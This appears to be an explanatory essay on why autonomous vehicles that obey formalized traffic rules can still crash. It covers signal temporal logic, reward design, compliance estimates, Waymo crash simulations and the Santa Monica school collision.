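# Collisions and Hazards That Full Compliance with Traffic Rules Does Not Prevent

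## What do traffic rules ask for, and how does a rule become a reward?

A traffic code is a country's set of rules for everyone who uses its roads. It covers speed limits, signals and signs, right of way at junctions, overtaking, and the distance vehicles must keep from each other. Human drivers use habit and judgement to apply the code, but software needs the rules in a more exact form. Engineers have therefore translated parts of traffic codes into formal logic, which a computer can check against a car's movement. They use these translations to test and train automated vehicles.

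A vehicle that obeys every rule in such a collection may still hit someone. How often that happens, and whether it counts as a failure of the rules, depends first on which rules the collection includes.

Some vocabulary is necessary before going further. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose driving someone is planning, training or judging. Its trajectory is its path together with its speed at each moment, so two cars that follow the same line through a bend at 20 and at 40 mph have different trajectories. A hazard is anything that could lead to harm, such as ice, a child near the kerb, or a parked van that blocks the view. A collision is physical contact with another road user or an object. Risk is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, summed over the harms:

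risk = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving past the van at a certain speed carries a 1 in 100 chance of a scraped mirror (severity 1) and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a grave injury (severity 10,000). The risk is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, and most of it comes from the rarer harm. Every trip past the van at that speed carries this risk, even though nearly all of them end without contact.

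### Specific rules, general clauses and the formalized part

Traffic rules differ in how much they leave to the driver's judgment. A specific rule sets a definite requirement, such as stopping at a red light or driving no faster than 30 mph. A general clause is open-ended, like an instruction to drive with due care. The UK Highway Code uses both for speed. As Dagda, Asodia and colleagues explain in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Rule 124 sets the maximum limits, while Rule 125 advises drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the traffic and the weather. A speed camera can establish whether a driver broke Rule 124, but people can disagree about whether 50 mph was too fast for a wet bend at dusk.

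A single provision often mixes the two. In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) sorted the road-traffic chapter of China's implementing regulation on traffic safety. Of its 49 articles, 25 concern how motor vehicles drive. Eleven of these restrict speed, three restrict distance, twelve regulate manoeuvres and four settle right of way, with some overlap. "Stop" and "turn around" have clear definitions there, but the duty not to "hinder" others does not, and some of the distance provisions require only a "safe" distance. The "sufficient distance" in German law is similarly vague. According to the survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, researchers who formalized that provision relied on court interpretations and on a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres (50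 metres at 100 km/h).

The rules that engineers have formalized are a third layer, smaller than the code. Manas and colleagues find that most research covers only a subset, such as motorway driving or basic signals, and they say that encoding even one country's full code is daunting. Researchers have built up the formalized rules by road type. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, formalized rules for dual carriageways. *TR2MTL* (2024) lists hand-made formalizations for intersections, interstates, safe distance and overtaking, which draw on selected provisions of the German code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Individual studies tend to be narrower still. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used two of seven existing motorway rules, added one of their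 own, and dropped some exceptions from one of the two because their data lacked the relevant road features.

The choice of rules also depends on what a computer can check. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) built a simulated driving test around 34 traffic signs, each with an automatic checker. They kept signs that impose an explicit, mandatory rule and left out warning signs, which are the signs that deal most directly with hazards. This is sensible for a benchmark, because a sign for a slippery road prescribes no definite act that a checker could look for.

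The strength of the claim that compliance is not enough differs by layer. For the formalized subset, the claim is clearly true. Smirnova and colleagues ran eight planners (the software that chooses a trajectory) that were given the sign in force and constraints that push the vehicle to obey it. These planners obeyed the sign in 94.3 to 98.4% of runs and collided in 10.9 to 28.5%. Even if every disobedient run had ended in a collision, the vehicle would have obeyed the sign and still crashed in at least 5 runs in 100. For one sign, numbered 4.1.4 in the Russian code, a separate planner that had learned from rule-abiding examples reached 100% compliance but collided in 37.5% of runs.

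These figures are weaker evidence about traffic codes than they may seem. Each scenario tests a single sign, so a vehicle that obeyed it may have broken another specific rule before crashing. A vehicle that crashes halfway through a turn may have no recorded violation only because it never finished the turn, a problem that Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge.

A car that follows every specific traffic rule may still be unable to avoid a collision, partly because a posted speed limit is usually the same in all weather. A car going exactly 30 mph in a 30 mph zone, in its lane and with a green light, may be unable to stop on ice for a child who steps out. How many real crashes happen this way is an open question.

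If general clauses count as rules, people can reasonably disagree about whether the claim is true. One may say that the driver on the ice was driving too fast for the conditions and so broke the code. On this reading, a fully compliant driver never causes an avoidable collision, almost by definition. But an engineer can then no longer use the clause to work out the right speed beforehand.

Dagda and colleagues tried to supply that speed for Rule 125. Their system sets separate speed thresholds for the road layout, the nearby road users, the weather and the visibility, and limits the vehicle to the lowest of the four. They present this as their own numerical interpretation of the rule. Formalizing the general clause turns it into a specific rule, and a vehicle can again comply while driving too fast for some condition that the four thresholds miss.

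A list of rules can also include the outcome itself. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalizes 19 driving objectives, and the first two are "no collisions" with vulnerable road users and with vehicles. A trajectory that satisfies both contains no collision with a road user. But these objectives are criteria for grading a finished trajectory, and they don't specify how to drive to avoid a collision. Full compliance is therefore more usefully defined as obeying every specific rule, with the general clauses kept separate.

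### Two rules in signal temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Signal temporal logic (STL) is the variant for quantities that change continuously, such as speed. Its operator G, for "globally", means "at every moment of the trajectory". The rule "always keep speed at or below the limit" becomes

G ( v(t) ≤ L )

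where v(t) is the speed of the ego vehicle at time t and L is the limit. The rule "always keep a safe distance to the vehicle ahead" becomes

G ( d(t) ≥ D(t) )

where d(t) is the gap to the vehicle ahead and D(t) is the gap that counts as safe at that moment.

The speed rule is complete as it stands. The distance rule has moved the whole difficulty into D. Chang and colleagues use a fixed threshold. Others compute D from speeds and braking, as in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model of careful driving from the company Mobileye. The rule also needs conditions before anyone can apply it to real traffic. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, it applies only to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and if that vehicle has just cut in, the ego vehicle gets a set time to restore the gap. Written out, the formula has the shape

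G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ no recent cut-in ⇒ d(t) ≥ D(t) )

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies".

STL also defines a number, called robustness, that measures how well a trajectory satisfies a formula. For a condition of the form "at or below a limit", robustness at one moment is the limit minus the value, as in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). For "at or above", it is the value minus the limit. The operator G then takes the smallest of these margins over the whole trajectory. A positive result means the trajectory satisfies the rule, a negative result means it violates the rule, and the size of the result shows by how much. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also gives this interpretation.

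Suppose a car drives at 23, 24 and 22 mph at three successive moments under a 25 mph limit. The margins are 2, 1 and 3 mph, and the robustness of the speed rule is the smallest of them, 1 mph. If a fourth reading shows 27 mph, its margin is −2 mph, and the robustness of the whole trajectory drops to −2 mph even though the car was under the limit at the first three readings. The distance rule works the same way. If the safe gap is 20 metres throughout, gaps of 30, 22 and 26 metres leave margins of 10, 2 and 6 metres and a robustness of 2 metres.

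When a formula joins two rules with "and", its robustness is the smaller of the two values; with "or", it is the larger. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the full recursive definition. In the example above, the smaller of 1 mph and 2 metres has no meaning until the designer decides how many metres count as equal to one mile per hour, which no traffic code specifies.

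Scoring involves other choices too. Taking the minimum counts only the worst moment, so a car that reaches 24 mph once gets the same robustness as one that holds 24 mph throughout. Chang and colleagues compared two scores for the gap to other vehicles, one using the single worst shortfall and the other the sum of all shortfalls. Switching between them reversed the preferred trajectory in 6 of the pairs they tested. Changing the definition of being on the correct side of the road reversed the preference in 69 pairs. They also found that the overlap between a car and the area off the road stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so they added a distance term to make a car far out in a field score worse than one just past the verge.

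More importantly for safety, the margin measures only how far the car's speed is below the limit. A car going 24 mph has a robustness of 1 mph both on an empty road and outside a school at closing time. The risk is very different in the two cases, but the speed formula has no term that reflects this.

### From formula to reward

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error, so nobody has to show it the correct action. At each step the agent observes its situation and takes an action, such as braking, and the training program returns a number called the reward. Over many runs the agent adjusts its policy, or way of choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward therefore has to reflect everything the designers want, because training gives the agent no incentive to avoid a harm that never lowers its total reward.

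A formalized rule can enter a driving system as a penalty for violation, a reward for margin, or a constraint that rejects plans. Three candidate plans under a 25 mph limit illustrate the difference. The penalty column uses the speed score of Chang and colleagues, which is the negative square of the speed over the limit. They devised it to grade trajectories, but it would also work as a penalty in training.

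| Highest speed in the plan | Penalty for violation | Payment for margin | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 0 | +5 | keep |
| 24 mph | 0 | +1 | keep |
| 27 mph | −4 | −2 | reject |

A penalty for breaking a rule does not distinguish between compliant plans. Huang and colleagues describe it as the direct way to encode a simple rule like a speed limit, but consider it too crude for rules that depend on context or can be satisfied to different degrees. Dagda and colleagues use a similar reward. Each rule that applies to the scene scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if the action violates it. The program averages these scores and adds 0.05 times the fraction of applicable rules satisfied. If two rules apply, an action receives 1.05 for satisfying both and 0.025 for satisfying only one. A gap one metre longer than required receives the same score as a gap fifty metres longer.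 The program then subtracts a term for deviation from what an expert driver did.

A reward based on the margin by which a plan satisfies a rule distinguishes between compliant plans. Huang and colleagues use this margin, called robustness, as the reward. They train on each rule in a separate phase, so they do not have to decide how a margin in miles per hour compares with one in metres. Robustness cannot be the only reward, because a parked car has the largest possible margin under a speed limit. Huang and colleagues ran into a related problem. Without a reward for reaching the destination, the agent's expected future reward shrank as it approached the goal, because fewer steps remained in which to earn any. They added a reward for progress along the route, with a weight of 8, compared with 10 for the rule.

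A constraint works outside the reward. The planner proposes a trajectory, a monitor evaluates the formulas on it, and the system discards any plan that violates one. Manas and colleagues describe several forms of this, including planners that rule out overtaking when they detect a no-passing zone. Lin and colleagues repair the plan instead of discarding it. Their program finds the latest moment at which a compliant continuation still exists, keeps the original plan up to that point and replaces the rest. A strict constraint leaves no plan to follow when every available plan breaks some rule, for example when a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a solid line. Designers then rank the rules in what the literature calls a rulebook, so that the system breaks the less important one. A constraint doesn't rank the plans that pass, so the system needs another way to choose among them.

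*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the widely used CARLA simulator, finds that most training pipelines optimize task success without an explicit rule-checking layer. Lin and colleagues similarly report that existing motion planning methods overlook traffic rules, learn them implicitly from data, or handle only some of them. Smirnova and colleagues found that eight standard planners without explicit access to the rules reached their destination while obeying the target sign in only 2.9 to 9.0% of cases, averaged over scenario types.

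## How many crashes would remain if everyone obeyed the traffic rules?

Elvik (1997) estimates that if all human road users in Norway fully obeyed traffic law, about 27% fewer people would be injured and about 48% fewer would be killed. Nearly three quarters of the injuries and about half of the deaths would remain. The share of crashes that would remain is probably even higher, because some laws make a crash less harmful without preventing it.

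### How researchers estimate the effect of compliance

Estimates of this kind usually start from two quantities for each law. One is p, the share of all driving that breaks the law. The other is the relative risk R, which is the risk per kilometre of drivers who break the law divided by the risk of drivers who obey it. If lawful driving has a risk of 1, the average risk across all traffic is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × R = 1 + p(R − 1)

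With perfect compliance the average would fall to 1, so the share of deaths prevented is

p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of all driving is over the speed limit and that speeding triples the risk of death. If everyone kept to the limit, deaths would then fall by 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%.

R is the hard part to estimate, as seat belts show. Elvik (2021), in *Legislation, Enforcement and Education for Traffic Safety*, reports that belt use in Norwegian traffic rose to nearly 97% by 2013, but stayed at about 60% among car occupants who died. The roughly 3% of traffic not using belts therefore accounted for about 40% of the deaths. That gives an R of about 22, and the formula implies that universal belt use would prevent 38% of car occupants' deaths.

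Seat belts are not that effective. If we assume, for illustration, that a belt halves the wearer's chance of dying, universal use would save half of the 40%, or 20%. The rest of the gap comes from the kind of driver who doesn't wear a belt. A drunk driver doing 130 km/h, for example, is still at higher risk than an average driver after fastening a belt. Elvik cites a Norwegian police study in which a high percentage of drivers in fatal crashes had criminal records, often for offences unrelated to traffic.

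Adding up the deaths that compliance with each law would prevent counts some deaths more than once, since one fatal crash can involve speeding, alcohol and an unworn seat belt. A common correction is to multiply the shares of deaths that would remain under each law. If compliance with three laws would separately prevent 20%, 15% and 10% of deaths, the share remaining is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.61. Compliance with all three would then prevent 39% of deaths, compared with 45% from addition.

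Multiplying works when the violations are unrelated, but they cluster. In Sweden, drivers who obey the laws on speed, seat belts and alcohol, and drivers who obey none of them, are both more common than they would be if violations occurred independently. When the same few people break all three laws, their deaths count toward all three percentages, and even the multiplied figure can be too high.

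### Which laws the estimates cover

Traffic law covers much more than where and how fast a vehicle moves. *Utviklingen i oppdagelsesrisiko for trafikkforseelser* (Elvik, 2010), a report on how likely Norwegian drivers are to get caught, considers how 15 kinds of violation contribute to crashes and injuries. Speeding, running red lights, illegal overtaking, failing to yield and following too closely are all visible in a vehicle's trajectory. Drink-driving, phone use and missed rest breaks concern the state of the driver. Seat belts and child restraints protect people in a collision but don't prevent it.

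The 48% covers all traffic laws, so trajectory rules alone could probably prevent a smaller share of deaths. Software cannot be drunk, so an automated vehicle complies with the drink-driving law without any rule in its planner.

According to a Swedish estimate that covered only speed limits, seat belts and sober driving, very high compliance with all three would at least halve road deaths, which is close to Elvik's result for Norway. Speeding accounted for the most deaths, at 150 to 200 a year, compared with 50 to 100 for the other two, though the alcohol figure was very uncertain. If this breakdown is roughly right, a large part of the benefit comes from speed limits, which are a rule about trajectories, although lower speeds save some lives by making collisions less severe rather than by preventing them.

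The later Norwegian estimates cover more than compliance with traffic rules. *The Potential for Reducing the Number of Killed or Seriously Injured* (Elvik and Høye, 2020; translated from their 2018 report) examines the maximum use of 33 safety measures. Two of its four scenarios represent an end to speeding, drink-driving and travel without a seat belt by putting three devices in every car: one that keeps the car within the speed limit, one that stops a drunk driver from starting it, and one that requires a fastened belt. Across the four scenarios, annual deaths fall from 106 in 2017 to between 40 and 60 in 2024 and 2030. But every scenario also includes new motorways, guard rails and road lighting, so the totals do not show how much of the fall comes from compliance.

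Elvik (2023), in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, estimates that deaths would fall by 50 to 70% and calls that estimate conservative. It covers speed limits, road design, road maintenance and vehicle safety as well as compliance, so the increase from 48% to 50–70% does not show that the benefit of obeying the law has grown.

Norwegian roads have also become much safer. Elvik and Høye (2022), in *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, report that deaths fell by 68.6% over that period. Norway had 341 road deaths in 2000, and 48% of that is about 164, more than the total for 2017. Driving with a blood alcohol level between 0.2 and 0.49 per mille was legal in the early 1980s but an offence by 2005, so perfect compliance now requires more. Only one of the Norwegian estimates, from 1997, isolates compliance, and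 its percentages may no longer hold.

### One compliant vehicle among ordinary drivers

Universal compliance is a long way off. Elvik calculated that the average Norwegian could speed on every trip for almost eight years before getting caught. The maker of an automated vehicle controls only that vehicle, which will share the road with people who run red lights.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*. All of them worked for Waymo, whose driverless taxi service operates in Chandler, Arizona. Chandler had 107 fatal collisions from 2008 to 2017, and they used the 72 that had adequate records, a suitable vehicle and a usable map. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how everyone had moved before impact, without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

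The team then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. In some runs the software replaced the initiator, the party whose unexpected action started the conflict, for example by turning left across oncoming traffic. In others it replaced the responder, who had to react. These labels do not indicate legal fault.

| Type of crash | Initiator replaced: avoided | Responder replaced: avoided | Responder replaced: less severe | Responder replaced: unchanged |
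|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | no responder | no responder | no responder |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 52 of 52 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

Many of the initiators had broken a specific rule. Thirteen of the 52 had run a red light, and the software avoided those crashes by stopping. Ten had drifted or lost control and left their lane. Another 24 had turned or crossed at an intersection without a signal to protect them. Right-of-way rules cover these manoeuvres, but obeying them also requires judging how fast other traffic is coming and whether the gap is long enough. The software never needed an emergency manoeuvre in the initiator's role.

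As the responder, the software still collided in 7 of 39 runs (18%). In three of these, another vehicle ran into it from behind, once while it stood at a red light. In the other four, someone turned left across its path at the last moment. The software braked, and the impact speed was 19 to 66% lower than in the original crash. In one case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph, which cut the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%.

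Compliance with specific rules cannot explain the 32 responder crashes that the software avoided. Scanlon and colleagues timed each run so that the simulated car, travelling at the speed it would normally choose, would collide with the other party if neither reacted. Keeping to the speed limit was therefore not enough to prevent a crash. The software avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without urgent action, for example by slowing gradually, and the other 12 by braking or steering hard. The 18% is the share of crashes that remained for a vehicle that both obeyed the rules and reacted well.

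The same timing hides one benefit of compliance. Some of the original responders may have been speeding, and an initiator might not have turned in front of a slower car. Scanlon and colleagues note that such conflicts might never arise with an automated vehicle.

The 18% is a rough estimate. With 39 cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 33%. The simulations left out most of the surrounding traffic, including any vehicles that might have blocked the view, and covered only roads with limits up to 45 mph. Every recorded road surface was dry. The software only narrowly avoided some of the intersection crashes. On the other hand, the simulated human never braked or swerved, which made the software's task harder. Simulating crashes that human drivers caused also cannot reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause. The record of driverless fleets on real roads is better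 evidence of those.

### Crashes that better perception would leave

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, approached the question using a national survey of crash causes in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020). The sample contained 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007, weighted to represent about 2.19 million (Mueller, 2022, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*). Each crash involved a call to the emergency medical services and at least one towed vehicle.

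The researchers sorted the drivers' errors into five groups: failing to perceive a hazard, mispredicting what others would do, planning badly, controlling the vehicle badly, and being incapacitated, for example by alcohol. They assumed that an automated vehicle would perceive better than a person and could not be incapacitated. Perception errors alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitation for 10%. Removing those crashes leaves 67%. Planning errors contributed to 41% of crashes, control errors to 23% and prediction errors to 17%, and some crashes fell into more than one group.

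IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) limits its estimate that automated vehicles would prevent only a third of crashes to systems that "drive too much like people". The remaining 67% assumes that software chooses speeds and manoeuvres as badly as today's drivers do. A vehicle that obeyed every specific rule would prevent some of those crashes, because speeding (23%) and illegal manoeuvres (15%) were common among the planning errors. It could still misjudge what another driver was about to do, choose the wrong evasive manoeuvre, or drive within the limit but too fast for the conditions. Mueller and colleagues expect all three errors to persist if designers build vehicles that drive like people.

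*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that overt errors, such as impaired driving or breaking traffic rules, cause about 50% of crashes. It describes the other half as seemingly the result of unavoidable hazardous situations. "Unavoidable" is too strong, because better sensors or prediction could prevent some of these crashes. As the paper points out, the familiar claim that human error causes 94% of crashes counts poor lookout and false assumptions about what others will do as human error.

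Some failures to see another vehicle are also rule violations. A driver who pulls out in front of a motorcycle he didn't see has failed to yield, even though he meant to obey the rule. Perfect compliance, taken literally, would require him to see every vehicle that has priority. An estimate based on that definition will count crashes as preventable by compliance even when drivers could avoid them only by seeing better.

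### Whether compliance makes drivers less vigilant

The calculation from p and R assumes that law-abiding drivers would keep driving as they do now. Laurent, Sangnier and Treibich (2021), in *Traffic safety and norms of compliance with rules*, argue that these drivers might pay less attention if they could rely on others to obey.

Their model takes two drivers who approach a junction on crossing roads, one with a red light and one with a green. A driver facing red stops with probability c, so a dangerous encounter occurs with probability 1 − c. The chance that an encounter ends in an accident is p(e), which falls as the driver's vigilance e rises (this p is not the share of driving that breaks a law). Vigilance has a cost, so drivers choose less of it when dangerous encounters are rare. The probability of an accident is

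P = (1 − c) × p(e)

As compliance (c) rises, fewer drivers run red lights, but a larger share of dangerous encounters end in an accident. Suppose half of all drivers stop at red and 10% of dangerous encounters end in an accident, so that P is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. If compliance rises to 60%, accidents become more common only if the accident rate per encounter exceeds 12.5%, because 0.4 × 0.125 is also 0.05. In the model, accidents can either fall steadily as compliance rises or increase at first and then fall, in a bell-shaped curve.

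Laurent and colleagues compared 40 countries using data from 1981 to 2018. They measured compliance by the share of survey respondents who said that an act such as speeding in a built-up area is "never justifiable". They then compared this share with road deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, controlling for income, vehicle numbers, the age of the population and several other factors. For all three road-related questions, deaths followed a bell-shaped curve as compliance rose, peaking where about 53% of people rejected speeding, 71% rejected drink-driving and 78% rejected taking someone else's car.

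This is weak evidence for the vigilance explanation. The surveys record what people say about rules, and nobody measured drivers' vigilance. The speeding result rests on 28 observations, one per country. None of the three questions is about red lights or right of way, the kind of rule in the model. Attitudes changed too little within countries for the researchers to follow each country over time, so the curve comes mostly from differences between countries, which may have other causes.

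Causation could also run the other way, since a high death toll may make people less tolerant of speeding. To reduce this problem, Laurent and colleagues repeated the analysis with attitudes to benefit fraud, fare dodging and bribery. They found the same bell shape, which they take as support. But fare dodging has no direct effect on how closely drivers watch a junction, so the result could also reflect a broader difference between countries that affects both attitudes and road deaths. Laurent and colleagues call their study exploratory and name omitted variables as a limitation.

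Even if the curve is right, it is not an argument against compliance. Laurent and colleagues recommend that governments keep promoting compliance through any initial rise in deaths, because accidents in their model are rarest when everyone obeys. The model has no accidents at full compliance, since a collision can happen only after someone runs a red light. On real roads, ice and children running out from behind parked cars can also cause collisions. If universal compliance made drivers less watchful, the harm would come from collisions like these, which the model leaves out.

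## How can a trajectory that breaks no rule end in a collision?

A vehicle that obeys every specific rule can still collide in four ways. Another road user may break a rule. Something may block the driver's view, making a legal speed too fast for the distance the driver can see. Two people who both obey the law may expect different things of each other. Or the lawful response to a hazard, often to stop and wait, may leave the vehicle in danger.

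Crashes often combine these mechanisms, but the remedies differ. Driving more slowly past parked cars prevents many collisions with people who step out from between them, but does very little to prevent one with an oncoming car that crosses the centre line.

### Another road user breaks a rule

Traffic rules assign space to each road user. For example, a green light gives a driver temporary use of a junction, and lane markings give her a lane. Under the principle that Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) call rights-based responsibility in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the whole system is safe if each vehicle drives safely within its assigned space. Many safety proofs for automated vehicles also assume that others obey the rules. The guarantee fails as soon as one driver enters space assigned to someone else.

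Early on 26 July 2026, a car struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, crossed the double yellow lines and hit the front left of a Waymo taxi in the opposite lane. The pedestrian suffered a serious injury, and both of the taxi's riders reported injuries. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* draws on the crash report that Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

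Quick reactions help little in a crash like this. Suppose two cars approach each other at 30 mph each, and one crosses the centre line when they are 20 metres apart. They meet in about three quarters of a second. If the lawful car takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², it slows by only about 4 mph before the impact.

The record of driverless taxis suggests that many of their crashes involve someone else's mistake, but it doesn't show how many. The Los Angeles Times, in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County between January and early October 2026. The Waymo was stationary in 82 of them (44%) and driving straight in 65. More than 80% caused no apparent injury. A stationary car isn't speeding or running a red light when it is hit, but it may have stopped where it should not have, or braked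 too abruptly for the driver behind to stop in time. The newspaper also describes three fatal crashes in San Francisco, Dallas and Arizona in which the Waymo did not appear to be at fault, though this doesn't establish that it obeyed every rule.

### A legal speed that is too fast for the view

A driver can respond only to what she can see. If a parked van hides a child until the child is 8 metres away, the driver has 8 metres to react and stop, whatever the speed limit is.

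The distance a car needs has two parts. It travels at full speed during the reaction time t, and then it slows at a rate a. From a speed v, the total stopping distance is

v × t + v² / (2a)

If the child appears at a distance D that is shorter than this, and the car has begun to brake before it reaches her, its speed at impact u follows from

u² = v² − 2a × (D − v × t)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) covers 5.6 of the 8 metres before the brakes act. Braking over the last 2.4 metres slows it only to about 21 mph. At 17 mph, the car covers 3.8 metres before braking and needs another 4.1 to stop, so it stops after about 7.9 metres, just short of the child.

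| Speed when the child appears 8 m ahead | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.4 m | stops after 6.6 m |
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | stops after 7.9 m |
| 18 mph | 4.0 m | hits the child at 7 mph |
| 20 mph | 4.5 m | hits the child at 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | hits the child at 21 mph |

Every speed in the table is legal under a 25 mph limit. A car travelling at 20 mph, 5 mph under the limit, still hits the child at 12 mph. The outcome worsens quickly above 17 mph because a faster car covers more of the 8 metres before braking and needs more room to stop.

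The highest speed at which the driver can avoid the collision depends on how much clear road they can see. With the same reaction time and brakes, it is about 11 mph when the driver can see 4 metres ahead, 17 mph at 8 metres and 22 mph at 12 metres. On a street lined with parked vehicles, this distance changes constantly, while the posted limit stays at 25 mph.

The result also depends on the assumed reaction time and braking. At 17 mph, a driver who takes a full second to react hits the child at about 16 mph instead of stopping. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², a driver who reacts in half a second hits the child at about 11 mph.

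A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017 involved both a blocked view and another driver's error. *Redefining “Safety” for Self-Driving Cars*, a Scientific American essay by a researcher who builds such vehicles, describes the crash from media reports. A woman in a Honda wanted to turn left across three oncoming lanes. Stopped traffic filled two of them and hid the third, where an Uber test car was driving itself at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone. She turned and hit the Uber as it entered the intersection.

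The essay argues that a human in the Uber's position might have noticed that drivers could be turning behind the stationary traffic, and slowed down. The Honda driver had to give way, so the crash could also be classed as rule-breaking by others. The Uber's software kept the car within the speed limit but did not adjust its speed for the lane it could not see into. With the reaction time and brakes used above, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 38 mph and half that from 25 mph.

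### The Santa Monica crash

In the best-documented recent case, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

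The Waymo had dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and headed north. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queued at the stop sign. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, went around its front and crossed quickly behind the next vehicle, a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. Since the queue was on its left, she had already crossed most of the Waymo's width.

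She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital. A Waymo employee assisting the car remotely from Michigan contacted the emergency services. The weather was clear and the road dry, so neither explains the crash.

NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. Its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), describes the obstruction a little differently, with the child running from behind a double-parked SUV. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In both accounts, the child came out next to a large vehicle.

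#### Was the speed lawful?

The crash site was in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, so 17 mph was lawful there. But a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

Newton argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, published by the local outlet Santa Monica Next, that the car was likely over the limit moments before the crash. That is possible, but the published figures don't establish it. The Waymo had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been gaining speed. If it braked at 7 m/s² and struck the girl at 6 mph, Waymo's upper bound, it began braking about 3.6 metres before the impact. It would then have had 8 to 9 metres after the end of the stricter zone to go from 15 to 17 mph, which takes a gentle acceleration of less than 1 m/s². The car's speed at the zone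 boundary would settle the question, but the NTSB has not published it.

Newton also writes that investigators found no evidence of speeding. The NTSB's preliminary account contains no finding on this, in either direction.

The boundary matters to whether the car would have hit the girl, as well as to the legal question. When a car brakes at a steady rate, the distance it covers is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225. So if the car had approached at 15 mph, with the same reaction time and braking, it would have stopped before reaching her. This rough calculation assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance, that the braking was steady, and that Waymo's speeds are right. The NTSB has given no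 impact speed.

Under those assumptions, the car would have avoided the collision if the limit that applied 12 metres earlier had also applied at the crash site. A program that compared the car's speed with the posted limits would have recorded the car as well below the limit there.

NHTSA is investigating the broader question of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near the school at drop-off time with young pedestrians present. It will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. Whether caution required a speed below 17 mph depends on the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others.

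#### Would a human driver have done worse?

Waymo presented the crash as evidence in favour of its software. In a statement printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The difference matters to the victim because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

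The printed statement doesn't name the model. Waymo's safety research has used a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). Such a model estimates when an attentive person would recognize the danger and start to brake. A simulation then calculates the speed at impact.

The claim is plausible as a statement about reactions. If both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s², one who starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the other hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph. A computer with sensors on all sides could easily have that much of an advantage over a person.

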